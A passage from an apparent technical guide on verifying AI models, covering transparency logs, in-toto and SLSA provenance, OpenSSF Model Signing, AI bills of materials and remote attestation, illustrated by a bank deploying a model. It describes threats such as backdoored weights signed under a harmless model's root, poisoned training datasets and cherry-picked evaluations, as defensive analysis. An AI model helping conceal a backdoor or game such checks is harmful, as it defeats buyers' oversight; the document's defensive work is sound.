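Registering a report, like signing it, doesn't make it true. If an auditor lied, the log would preserve the lie, which may help the bank in court later but doesn't help it decide whether to run the model. Other issuers can register statements that contradict the report, and the bank then has to choose whom to believe.

The order of entries can mislead too. Suppose the auditor signs an unfavourable report in May, the developer fixes the problems, and the auditor signs a favourable report in July. If the auditor registers the July report first, a reader who assumes that the newest entry is the latest finding will think that the developer got worse. A dishonest auditor could exploit the same assumption by registering an old favourable report after a newer unfavourable one. RFC 9943 says that readers can't assume entries were registered in the order they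 were signed unless the log's policy guarantees it. The auditor should put the dates of its audit in the signed part of the statement, although the bank still has to trust the auditor to give the right dates.

### An auditor who logs only good news

Suppose the auditor completes ten audits, seven favourable and three unfavourable, and registers only the favourable ones. All seven receipts are valid. Every consistency proof succeeds, and the witnesses sign each root, because nobody has tampered with the log.

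Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can choose which statements to register, and advise relying parties to reject statements without receipts from a log they trust. This works well for certificates, because a false certificate is useless until somebody shows it to a browser. It helps much less with audits, because the auditor and its clients don't want to show the bank the three bad reports. The bank therefore never sees them and can't reject them for lacking a receipt.

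Auditors could be required to log every report they sign. Chrome has introduced such a rule for CAs. DigiCert says CAs previously had to log only certificates intended for browsers, but had to begin logging all web certificates by 15 June 2026. People can enforce this rule when they come across a certificate that isn't in any log. Similarly, if one of the three bad reports leaked, its signature would prove that the auditor had broken the rule. But confidential reports seldom leak, and the auditor could evade the rule by leaving bad reports unsigned.

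A stronger rule would require the auditor to register each audit before it knows the result. The opening entry would identify the developer, the systems, the criteria and a completion date. The auditor would have to close the entry with a report or an explanation of why the audit stopped. In our example, the log would show ten opening entries and seven reports, and anyone could see that three audits were overdue. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule for clinical trials in 2005 because companies were publishing successful trials and withholding the others.

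The evaluator needs the same discipline, because it could run its 1,000 requests five times with slightly different settings and log only the run with 970 refusals. If it had to register digests of the requests, settings and scoring rule beforehand, the bank could check whether the published result came from the planned test. One of the individual SCITT drafts concerns criteria set before an evaluation runs.

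An auditor could still evade the stronger rule by doing an informal audit first and registering only the audits it expected to end well. The log can't reveal unregistered audits, so someone other than the auditor has to report them. Developers could be required to register every auditor they hire, and a regulator could compare that list with the auditors' own entries. If an auditor and a developer both kept quiet, only a whistleblower or an inspection of their contracts and invoices would expose them. A legal duty to hold an audit every year, such as the one Illinois will impose from 2028, makes a missing report easy to spot, but it doesn't reveal a second auditor whose findings the developer hid.

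Some developers will object that opening entries disclose their plans. The auditor could replace the developer's name with a salted commitment, so that outsiders could count overdue audits without learning whose they were. The bank would know that this auditor had left three audits unfinished, but not whether any of them concerned its own supplier. The auditor would have to give a regulator all ten salts, because if it could choose which entries to reveal, it could again show only the good ones.

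## Signed statements about software and models: in-toto, SLSA and OpenSSF Model Signing

A log can keep the evaluator's statement for years, but the bank's software still has to interpret its claims. Software developers faced this problem before AI developers did, and one of their solutions was *in-toto*, an open-source framework for recording how people make software. It gives all statements the same outer structure.

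### The in-toto Statement

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields. The evaluator could use them to report its refusal test like this (the digest is invented, and real types are longer identifiers in the style of web addresses):

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-1", "digest": {"sha256": "77c2…0b"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "eval/result/v1",
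  "predicate": {"refused": 970, "requests": 1000}
}
```

The `_type` field gives the version of the outer form, so that a program knows how to read the rest.

The `subject` field lists the artifacts the statement is about. Each entry needs a digest, and software matches artifacts by digest alone. An issuer can leave out an entry's name if it doesn't matter, as in a vulnerability scan whose results apply to a file whatever it is called.

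An entry can hold several digests of one artifact, made with different hash functions, and in-toto treats two entries as matching if any of these digests agree. If the evaluator lists both a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 digest for a weight file, and a dishonest developer has prepared a backdoored file with the same SHA-1 digest, a program that accepts SHA-1 will report a match even though the SHA-256 digests differ. The specification leaves issuer and reader to agree on acceptable algorithms, so the bank should configure its software to ignore SHA-1.

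The `predicateType` field identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` contains the details. An issuer can omit `predicate` if the type is enough to express the claim, for example "passed malware scan".

Quite different claims fit into this form:

| Issuer | Subject | Predicate type | What the predicate contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model | Model signature | The list of files and their digests |
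| Developer's training platform | The model | Provenance | Code, datasets and settings |
| Evaluator | The model | Test result | 970 refusals in 1,000 requests |
| Auditor | The audit report | Audit summary | Dates, criteria and deviations |

The auditor's statement lists the audit report as its subject, because a subject needs a digest and a company has none. If the statement listed the model instead, readers could think that the audited controls had protected that model's weights.

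### Claims the bank's software doesn't recognise

If the evaluator starts publishing results as eval/result/v2 and the bank's software can read only v1, the software can still check the signature, confirm that the statement is about the bank's model, and store it. SLSA recommends a separate statement layer partly for this reason. But the software can't determine whether the result is good. Its policy requires a v1 result, so it should treat that result as missing and pass the new statement to a person.

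Under the rules in a release candidate of SLSA's provenance format, the type changes only when a new version is incompatible with the old one, and software ignores fields it doesn't recognise. So if the evaluator adds a field for the version of its scoring program, the type stays the same and older software still works.

That is safe only if the new field doesn't weaken the claim. Suppose the evaluator added "excluded: requests in French" to a v1 result. Older software would skip the field and apply the 97% to every language. SLSA requires compatible changes to be "monotonic", meaning that ignoring new information must never turn a refusal into an approval. The evaluator should therefore use a new type for results with exclusions.

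Whole statements can cause the same problem. If the auditor withdraws its report by issuing a statement with a new predicate type, software that doesn't recognize the type will keep accepting the report. The bank would be safer requiring a recent statement that the audit still stands, because a missing statement would then lead to a refusal.

### SLSA provenance for a training run

SLSA's own predicate, *provenance*, records how a platform produced an artifact. In October 2023 Google argued that it needs no special extension for machine learning, because training is a kind of "build" that turns input data into output data. The fields would correspond roughly as follows:

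| Part of the record | Ordinary software | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The finished program | The model |
| Parameters | Build command and options | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps |
| Dependencies | Source code and libraries | Training code, libraries, datasets, any pretrained model |
| Builder | A build service | A training cluster |

If somebody later found a flaw in a training library, Google says, users could search these records for the models that need retraining.

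How far the bank can trust such a record depends on who produced it. SLSA's build levels express this:

| Build level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists, though anyone might be able to forge it |
| 2 | A hosted platform, not somebody's own computer, creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach |

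SLSA 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers how an organisation protects its source code. A developer could apply the track to training code with little change.

Build levels are harder to apply to a large model. Google acknowledged in 2023 that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. It also recommended existing SLSA build services only for training that doesn't need GPUs or similar chips, which rules them out for the bank's 70-billion-parameter model. The developer would have to generate provenance on its own cluster.

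The developer's cluster could meet level 3. An engineer who tampered with a training run could not then sign a false record of it. But the developer runs the cluster and controls its key, so even level 3 gives the bank little protection if the developer is dishonest.

With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check the record by repeating the build and comparing digests. SLSA doesn't require this, but it is a useful check on the build platform. If the developer trained its model on 2,000 GPUs for 60 days, repeating the run would take 2.88 million GPU-hours, or $5.76 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Even if the bank paid for a second run, it would probably get different weights, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, and the differences grow over many training steps.

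Long training runs also stop and restart. If the developer's run failed 40 times and resumed each time from a saved copy, the model would come from 41 shorter runs. A complete history needs a record for each one, and each record after the first should list the saved copy its run resumed from as a dependency. If the developer lost the seventeenth record, the bank could trace the model back only as far as the eighteenth run.

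In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a fuller list of training claims, which includes the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the code, the software environment, the type of chip, and a checksum of the training logs. They would hash the settings and hardware details, presumably to keep them private. Common settings are easy to guess, so these hashes would need a salt.

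### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has applied in-toto's format to models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced OpenSSF's software in April 2025. In June, OpenSSF named the model-signing format OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

An OMS signature is a single file, usually called model.sig, that sits next to the model. It contains a *Sigstore bundle*, which has two parts:

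```
{
  "verificationMaterial": {certificate, log entry, time},
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "payload": "eyJf…",
    "signatures": [{"sig": "MEUC…"}]
  }
}
```

The first part holds what the bank needs to check the signature. If the developer used an ordinary key or certificate instead of Sigstore's short-lived ones, Red Hat explains, this part holds the public key or the chain of certificates. The second part is a DSSE envelope. Its payload looks like gibberish because it is in base64, a way of writing any data as plain characters. Decoded and abbreviated, it is an in-toto statement:

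```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "model-1", "digest": {"sha256": "77c2…0b"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {"method": "files", "hash_type": "sha256"},
    "resources": [
      {"name": "config.json",           "digest": "5c1e…a7"},
      {"name": "tokenizer.json",        "digest": "b09d…3f"},
      {"name": "weights-1.safetensors", "digest": "e47a…10"},
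      {"name": "weights-2.safetensors", "digest": "216f…c8"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The manifest is the list under "resources". The digest in the subject is the model's root, which the library computes by joining the four file digests in order and hashing the result. It differs from the root 9d3b…41 in the earlier example, which was a hash of the whole manifest, including the names.

The bank's software checks the record in five steps:

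1. It checks that the certificate is genuine, that it names the developer's account and login provider, and that the log entry is valid.
2. It checks the signature on the envelope.
3. It checks that the payload is an in-toto statement whose predicate type is an OMS signature.
4. It joins and hashes the four listed digests, and compares the result with 77c2…0b.
5. It hashes the bank's own files with the settings under "serialization", and compares every name and digest with the list.

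Step 4 guards against a dishonest developer, who could sign a list of a backdoored model's files together with the root of the harmless model that the evaluator tested. The evaluator's statement names only the root, so the 970 refusals would then appear to apply to the backdoored files.

| What somebody did | Where the check fails |
|---|---|
| Signed a different model from their own account | Step 1 |
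| Changed a digest inside model.sig | Step 2 |
| Changed one byte of the weights | Step 5 |
| Deleted config.json, or renamed it config.old | Step 5 |
| Swapped the names of the two weight files | Step 5 |
| Added a script called load.py | Step 5, unless the bank has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Supplied an old release with its genuine signature | Nowhere |

Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option to ignore unsigned files. This is convenient if the bank keeps its own notes in the model's folder, but verification would also pass if someone added a malicious script there.

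### One subject or four?

Descriptions of OMS differ on what the subject of the signed statement is. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the overview that comes with the software, describes the statement's subjects as a list of file paths and digests, as does the copy maintained by securesign. But ralphbean writes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a question on the project's discussion page, that the subject is the root digest.

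The record above follows the second account, which fits the software better. The technical documentation for the same version, also from Sigstore, says a custom predicate identifies all the model's components, which would be redundant if the subjects already did so. The other description probably dates from an earlier design. A change to the library titled *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects* listed every file as a subject and came with a warning about the risks.

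If the statement had four subjects, a general in-toto program could hash config.json, find its digest among them and report success. Even if it checked every file it had, it would not detect that weights-2 was missing or that two files had swapped names. A single root prevents this because no file has the digest 77c2…0b, so the program has to compute the root from the whole model.

But general in-toto programs need OMS software to compute the root. The root also leaves out file names, so the bank can't use it to detect a renamed file. It therefore can't rely on the evaluator's statement alone to show that the model is intact. The bank should check the developer's OMS signature first, then use the root to find the evaluator's result.

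### Why CoSAI chose OMS

CoSAI considered three other formats for the manifest: SPDX (for bills of materials), C2PA (for recording where photos and videos come from) and OCI (for *container images*, which package a program with everything it needs to run). It rejected them because they do more than a model signature needs. It also considered Notary, a tool for signing containers, but says that Notary depends on Docker and similar tools, whereas most machine-learning developers prefer to distribute models as self-contained sets of files.

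Some buyers will want the extra functions, though. SPDX is an international standard that many companies already use, as CoSAI acknowledges. A developer can use both by signing its files with OMS and publishing an SPDX inventory as a separate statement about the same root.

CoSAI's other objection, that Notary and in-toto "don't scale for large models", is less clear, because OMS itself uses an in-toto statement. CoSAI may be referring to in-toto's older signing tools. Its recommendation is also not independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google edited the CoSAI paper and chairs the OMS project.

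CoSAI calls OMS extensible because a developer could add a model card, a standard description of a model, to the signed statement. Maruseac and colleagues also hope to include training data sources, hardware and compliance details. An in-toto statement has only one predicate, so these would have to be new fields in the OMS predicate. The developer would then have to sign the whole record again to correct a typo in the model card. Putting the added information in separate statements avoids re-signing the whole record and lets an evaluator sign its own results.

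In an individual proposal to the IETF, Sharif objects that Sigstore signs model files but doesn't cover training data provenance or a model's outputs. A separate statement could cover provenance. The lack of coverage for outputs matters more to customers who rent a model.

### Three levels of maturity

CoSAI describes three stages through which an organisation's model signing can develop:

| Level | What CoSAI expects | In the bank's case |
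|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | A signature links the model's contents to its creator | The developer signs the four files |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Signatures also link a model to the models and data it came from | The bank can trace a fine-tuned copy to the original |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy integration | Detailed statements that software can check against a policy | The bank's software reads the training record and test results before it loads the model |

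CoSAI's levels describe how much an organisation reports and what others can do with it. Unlike SLSA's build levels, they indicate little about how hard a report would be to falsify. A developer could reach CoSAI's level 3 with detailed training records that any of its engineers could have forged, but those records would meet only SLSA's level 1.

CoSAI recommends that a buyer's software "gracefully degrade" when a supplier offers only basic signatures. An attacker who controls the host could abuse this by deleting the provenance and test results that the developer normally supplies. The bank's software might then treat the developer as a less mature supplier and apply a weaker check. The bank should record which statements it expects from each supplier and treat a missing one as a warning.

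### Who signs models

CoSAI's main example of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed its new NGC models since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signed models at scale, but does so in a section that promotes NVIDIA's work. It does not say how many customers check the signatures.

IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental and warns that later versions may be incompatible. A bank that built this check into its systems would have to be ready to update it.

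Hugging Face matters most to many developers because they get their models there. According to ralphbean's 2025 discussion, it had no feature for signing the models it received, though the OMS project planned to approach the company about one. Uploaders could still include their own model.sig, which the hub can store like any other file. Sigstore's announcement of the software had also proposed integration with hubs.

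A hub's signature would show that the bank's files are the ones the hub received. It shouldn't replace the developer's signature, because the hub can't know whether those files are what the developer meant to release. CoSAI recommends that hubs also check signatures when a model arrives. They could then reject a model with an invalid signature or with files that the manifest doesn't list.

Buyers would probably check signatures more often if the check were automatic. In 2023 Google suggested that machine-learning libraries could check a model's signature whenever they load it. It also wanted hubs to display a badge on signed models, though a badge alone wouldn't show the bank who had signed them.

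### Keeping statements with the model

By the time the bank uses a model, it may have statements from the developer, a hub, an evaluator and its own staff. SLSA's overview still lists where to keep them as undecided. ralphbean describes storing each statement as a separate file next to the model, but prefers one file that holds them all, with each new statement on a new line.

The shared file can break the developer's signature. If the developer's manifest includes the file, the OMS check fails as soon as the bank adds a test result, because the file's digest changes. If the manifest leaves the file out, people can add statements without failing the check, but they can also delete them. I would leave it out, because each statement has its own signature and a good policy checks that the required ones are present.

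Container registries avoid the problem by storing each statement separately and linking it to the model, so adding statements does not change the digest that identifies the model.

### From statements to a decision

The bank's policy has to cover missing statements as well as bad ones. It might look like this:

| Statement | Accepted signer | Condition | If it is missing or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
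| OMS signature | The developer's release account | All files match | Block the model |
| Provenance | The developer's training platform | No dataset on the bank's list of poisoned data | Hold for review |
| Test result | The evaluator | Same root, and at least 950 refusals from the agreed 1,000 requests | Hold for review |
| Audit summary | An auditor the bank has approved | Less than a year old, no deviations | Hold for review |

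The four-file model passes the first test because all the digests match, and the third because 970 exceeds 950.

The bank may run the model on hundreds of servers, and having each one evaluate every statement would be wasteful. Its security team could instead apply the policy once and sign a *verification summary attestation* (VSA), a statement that the model passed. Each server then checks that summary and hashes its own copy of the files.

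The servers now depend on the security team's account, so an attacker who took it over could approve any model. A summary can also become outdated. If the evaluator withdraws its result in May, a server that relies on a summary from April will keep running the model. The bank could make summaries expire after a week, which would limit the delay but require the team to repeat the checks.

### An admission gate for models

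Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that applies a policy like this before anyone trains, fine-tunes or deploys a model. Its inputs are the model, its training claims and its release claims. The training claims are in-toto predicates signed through Sigstore. The release claims include the file format, any embedded code, scan results, and the permissions the model needs, such as internet access.

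The gate checks the file format and does not load files in unsafe ways. It verifies any signatures and provenance, then scans the packages and files for malicious code. For risky models, it can also use reports from security tools that monitor the model as it runs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons in machine-readable form.

In the worked example, a team downloads a model from a public hub in a format that can run code when someone opens it. The model has no signing identity. The gate scans it, quarantines it and records what is missing. The team can repackage the model in a safe format or obtain a signature or provenance for it. If the organisation also opens the model in an isolated test environment and it starts unexpected programs or tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

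Quarantine makes this design more practical than one that can only accept or reject a model. Many honest developers don't sign their models or record how they trained them, so people might not tolerate a gate that blocked every model missing this information. But somebody has to review the quarantined models, and staff under pressure could start approving them without checking.

Tan and colleagues haven't tested any of this. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for an evaluation but no results, so it doesn't show that the gate catches attacks, runs quickly enough, or gives reviewers the information they need.

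They plan to test it on three kinds of attack: a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They accept that scanning can't reliably find subtle backdoors, so the third case would mainly test whether the gate quarantines models with too little provenance. A backdoored model with complete, validly signed records might pass the gate.

The plan's main measure, *coverage*, is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. But a gate that quarantined every model could score 100%, so the plan also counts false alarms on a set of clean models and measures how often staff make exceptions to the policy. If the bank checked 200 harmless models a month and the gate quarantined 20% of them, staff would have 40 false alarms to review, which would take 80 hours at two hours each.

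## Bills of materials for AI systems

A *bill of materials* (BOM) is a machine-readable inventory of what a product contains. A software BOM lists a program's libraries and other components, with their versions and licences. A model's BOM lists its files, the model it started from, the datasets, and the software needed to run it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) make the usual distinction between provenance, which covers how an artifact was built, and a BOM, which covers what it contains. A test result, such as 970 refusals, covers how the artifact behaves.

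The distinction between what a system contains and how it was made is less clear for AI. A program contains its libraries, so the bank can scan it and often find one that the supplier forgot to list. The four model files don't contain a copy of the training data, and no known scan of the weights reliably produces a list of datasets. A dataset entry in a BOM therefore describes how the model was made, and the bank has to trust whoever supplied it.

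### Finding the models trained on a poisoned dataset

Suppose the bank runs 40 models and keeps a BOM for each. Researchers announce that somebody planted harmful examples in web-text-3, a public dataset with the digest 8d20…f1. The bank's software searches the BOMs for that digest and finds it in three. A model fine-tuned from a poisoned one may inherit its backdoor, so the software also follows the entries for base models and finds five more models that may be affected.

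For 25 of the other 32 models, the suppliers say that the dataset lists are complete all the way back, while the lists for the remaining seven have gaps. If the bank trusts the lists, it can suspend eight models, question the suppliers of seven and keep 25 running. The law firm Morgan Lewis's briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) warns that without such records, companies may struggle to identify which products a tainted dataset affects.

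SLSA provenance that listed the datasets would support the same search, but only the training platform can produce good provenance. Anybody can write a BOM for a model from whatever they know about it, so BOMs are easier to obtain than good provenance but also more prone to error.

An edited copy of web-text-3 has a different digest, so the bank will find it only if the BOM also records which dataset the copy came from.

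### How software got two formats

SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) began in 2010 at the Linux Foundation, an industry body, so that companies could tell each other which open-source licences applied to their software. CycloneDX originated in 2017, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). It came from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and its early users mostly wanted to find components with known vulnerabilities. Each format has since added support for most of the other's original uses.

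Governments asked for inventories without choosing between the two. After a presidential order in May 2021, a US agency published the minimum contents of a software BOM and accepted both formats, so suppliers had little reason to switch. The legal force of these requests varies a great deal, as Morgan Lewis's briefing shows:

- Makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to submit a BOM to the US Food and Drug Administration since March 2023, and the agency may refuse an application if the BOM is deficient.
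- Federal agencies were to obtain BOMs from software suppliers "where appropriate". In January 2026 the White House budget office replaced the memoranda behind this with an approach in which each agency judges the risk.
- The Commerce Department proposed that carmakers file BOMs to show that they had avoided certain Chinese and Russian technology. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, it let them keep their evidence, which can be a BOM, and hand it over on request.

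The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, makes the software BOM a compliance document (Trent, 2026, *SBOMs Under Pressure*).

### One model in both formats

Suppose the developer built model-1 by training an existing model, base-0, on web-text-3, and released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. An abbreviated CycloneDX record looks like this:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX", "specVersion": "1.7",
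  "metadata": {"component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "model-1",
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-0"}]},
    "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"ref": "data-1"}]}}
  }},
  "components": [
    {"type": "data", "bom-ref": "data-1", "name": "web-text-3",
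     "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "8d20…f1"}]}]
}
```

Almost everything sits inside the entry for the model. SPDX instead uses a flat list of things, followed by a list of relationships between them (real identifiers are longer):

```
[
  {"type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "m1", "name": "model-1"},
  {"type": "ai_AIPackage", "spdxId": "b0", "name": "base-0"},
  {"type": "dataset_DatasetPackage", "spdxId": "d1",
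   "name": "web-text-3", "verifiedUsing": [
     {"type": "Hash", "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "8d20…f1"}]},
  {"type": "simplelicensing_LicenseExpression", "spdxId": "l1",
   "simplelicensing_licenseExpression": "Apache-2.0"},

  {"type": "Relationship", "from": "m1",
   "relationshipType": "descendantOf", "to": ["b0"]},
  {"type": "Relationship", "from": "m1",
   "relationshipType": "trainedOn", "to": ["d1"]},
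  {"type": "Relationship", "from": "m1",
   "relationshipType": "hasDeclaredLicense", "to": ["l1"]}
]
```

OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, allows CycloneDX users to describe a dataset in a separate entry or, in a shorter form, inside the model's own entry. It recommends the separate entry for most security work because that form can carry the dataset's full history. The guide also shows how to list every file in a model's repository and mark the list as complete.

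| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Linux Foundation | OWASP and Ecma International |
| Version | 3.0.1 (2024) | 1.7 (2025) |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC adopted version 2.2.1 in 2021, before SPDX had AI fields | ECMA-424 covers version 1.7, including models |
| Fields for models | Type, training, settings, limitations, energy use, degree of autonomy | Task, architecture, training approach, intended uses, limitations, energy use |
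| Datasets | Separate relationships for training and testing | One list for both |
| Test results | Pairs of names and values | Value, part of the test used, confidence interval |
| Signature | Outside the document | Can go inside the document |

Embedding the signature in the BOM keeps the two together, but the bank's software must convert the JSON to a canonical encoding before checking the signature. A developer can avoid that step by putting either kind of BOM in a DSSE envelope as the predicate of an in-toto statement.

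### What a converter loses

If the developer publishes an SPDX file and the bank's software reads only CycloneDX, somebody has to convert the file. The conversion can keep the names, digests and licence in the example because both formats have fields for them.

Converting a bill of materials from SPDX to CycloneDX may lose the difference between training and test data. SPDX has separate relationships, trainedOn and testedOn, while CycloneDX uses one list for both kinds of dataset. Suppose a dataset, web-text-3, contains poisoned examples, and the developer only tested model-1 on it. The examples never affected the model's weights, but a bank relying on the converted file might suspend the model anyway. The converter could record the distinction in a free-text field, but this helps only if the bank's software reads that field. Converting from CycloneDX to SPDX can also be imprecise, because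 SPDX has no dedicated field for a confidence interval.

Conversion also breaks the developer's signature. The bank should check the signature first, convert the file itself, and keep the original. If it accepts a file that someone else converted, it is trusting them.

### What governments want in an AI inventory

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held in 2023 that software BOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision for such BOMs in June 2025. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) then published 50 minimum elements in seven groups: the BOM itself, the system, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

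Several elements of the guidance would help the bank directly. It asks for digests of the model and datasets, the predecessor of a fine-tuned model, and, for each dataset, the licence, the origin and any other dataset it was largely derived from. It distinguishes the *author* of a BOM from the *producer* of the model, and asks the author to sign the BOM. An author who can't access the model files, as with a rented model, should mark the digest as unknown.

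Other elements are much vaguer. "Security metrics", for example, could hold the evaluator's 970 refusals. But if the developer copies that number into its BOM, only the developer's signature covers it, so the bank should get the result from the evaluator's own statement.

The working group also considered an element for how autonomous a system is but left it out, partly because countries may handle autonomy through safety rules. SPDX already has a field for autonomy.

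The elements are voluntary, and the guidance does not prescribe a format. The working group adds that a BOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. On 29 July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued with agencies from many other countries, set a new baseline for software BOMs. It replaces the 2021 list and also applies to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. A developer that follows both the G7 and CISA guidance would add the G7's elements to CISA's general ones.

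### Inventories that the developer declares

Most of these fields contain whatever the developer enters. Model cards offer some evidence of how complete those entries are likely to be, though only indirectly, since they are not BOMs. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. Even a completed training section may leave out a dataset.

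When software generates a BOM from a model card, the card's gaps carry over. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) discusses ALOHA, a tool that generates inventories for Hugging Face models from their published metadata. ALOHA can't detect a substituted model or an unreported change to the data because it doesn't observe the training.

Filled-in fields can be wrong too. OWASP's guide uses the model Qwen-7B to show how to record a test score. The example gives a score of 58.2 and a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. The interval seems to be centred on the confidence level, 95 per cent, instead of on the score. The example stores all three numbers as text, so a program that checks only whether the fields are present and well-formed would accept it.

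Labelling each entry with its source would help. kBs-aibom, the tool Koch describes, marks entries as declared, inferred or unresolved and points to the evidence for them. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* says the standard itself will include a record of who made each claim, by what technique and with how much confidence. One document could then contain conflicting claims from a supplier and an auditor, each attributed to its source. OWASP planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

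### AIBoMGen: an inventory that the platform records

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a prototype that takes the job of writing the inventory away from the developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data), but can't run any code of its own. The platform then does the rest:

1. A worker downloads the inputs and trains the model in an isolated container.
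2. It records the settings, the software environment and the results.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record of the digests.
4. It writes a CycloneDX BOM that refers to this record, and signs the BOM as well.

The bank can upload the BOM to the platform to have both signatures checked, or upload a single file to have its digest compared with the record.

The extra work took about 0.4 seconds per run, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is 2.9% of the shortest run and 0.2% of the longest. These were small models on a machine with one consumer graphics card, and hashing takes longer with more data. At 1 GB a second, a 10-terabyte dataset would take nearly three hours to hash, though that is only 0.2% of a 60-day training run.

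There is less evidence on security. According to the paper's abstract, AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications to all artifacts", but the evaluation describes types of attack and the defence against each without reporting how many attacks the researchers tried or how many the platform caught. Digests and signatures should expose a file changed after training, but an attacker who broke out of the container or stole the platform's signing key could still produce a false BOM with a valid signature. The platform checks that a dataset is well-formed but not whether it is poisoned.

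Even here, some entries rest on the developer's word:

| Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Digest of the dataset file | The platform |
| Training settings and software | The platform |
| Digest of the finished model | The platform |
| Dataset's origin and licence | The developer |
| How somebody trained the base model | The developer, unless the base model has a platform BOM of its own |

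Vandendriessche and colleagues say that the BOM can record details such as consent and licensing as "verifiable fields". The bank can verify that nobody has changed a field since the platform signed it, but the signature doesn't prove that anyone gave consent, because the platform didn't witness it.

An observed digest is much better evidence than a declared one when a developer is careless, because the platform records the digest of web-text-3 even if somebody forgets to mention the dataset. But a developer that wants to hide the dataset can shuffle its rows before uploading it, and the recorded digest will then match no known dataset. An investigator would have to open the stored dataset and compare its contents with web-text-3 to discover this.

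AIBoMGen's restrictions rule out the bank's model. The platform supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. A developer who wants to use another library or their own training script has to wait for the platform's operators to vet and add it. Vandendriessche and colleagues say the guarantee requires these restrictions, because a developer who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the BOM.

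The guarantee also depends on who runs the platform. If the developer ran it, the bank would again have to trust the developer, as with a SLSA record from the developer's own cluster. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Large developers would probably resist giving an outside platform their data and methods, and few outsiders could supply 2,000 GPUs for 60 days. The prototype's designers hope that trusted execution environments will eventually let developers run their own code while the hardware attests to what ran.

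## Evidence about a computation: hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose the bank rents the developer's model from a hosting company instead of running it. The developer's signature still covers the four files, but the bank never receives them; it only sends a prompt and gets text back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a host could save money without the customer noticing. It could send requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy, store the weights with fewer bits than advertised, skip layers, drop the start of a long conversation, or reuse its answer to a similar question.

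A file signature supports a claim about bytes, which anyone with a copy of the file can check later. The bank now needs a claim about an *execution*, namely that a certain program ran these weights on this prompt and produced this reply. Once the run ends, the bank has nothing to hash. Someone else with the weights could repeat the request, but even an honest repeat may produce a different reply, because GPU rounding can vary between runs, as it does in training. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that one different word early in the reply can change every word after it.

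The host could instead supply a report from hardware that it can't easily falsify, or a mathematical proof about the computation.

### How a machine reports what it is running

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). Its main roles fit the bank's case as follows:

| Role | Who plays it | What they do |
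|---|---|---|
| Attester | The host's server | Produces signed evidence about itself |
| Endorser | The chip maker | Vouches for the key that signs the evidence |
| Reference value provider | Whoever publishes the firmware and programs | Lists the measurements that genuine copies should give |
| Verifier | A service the bank trusts | Compares the evidence with those lists |
| Relying party | The bank | Decides whether to send its prompt |

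The host owns the server, so the evidence is credible only if part of the server is outside the host's control. That part is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE). Its signing key is in the hardware, and the chip maker certifies the matching public key.

The server measures itself in stages as it starts. Code that the maker fixed in the chip hashes the first program before starting it. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the program that runs the model. In a common arrangement, the chip keeps a running value that software can add to but can't overwrite:

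new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next program)

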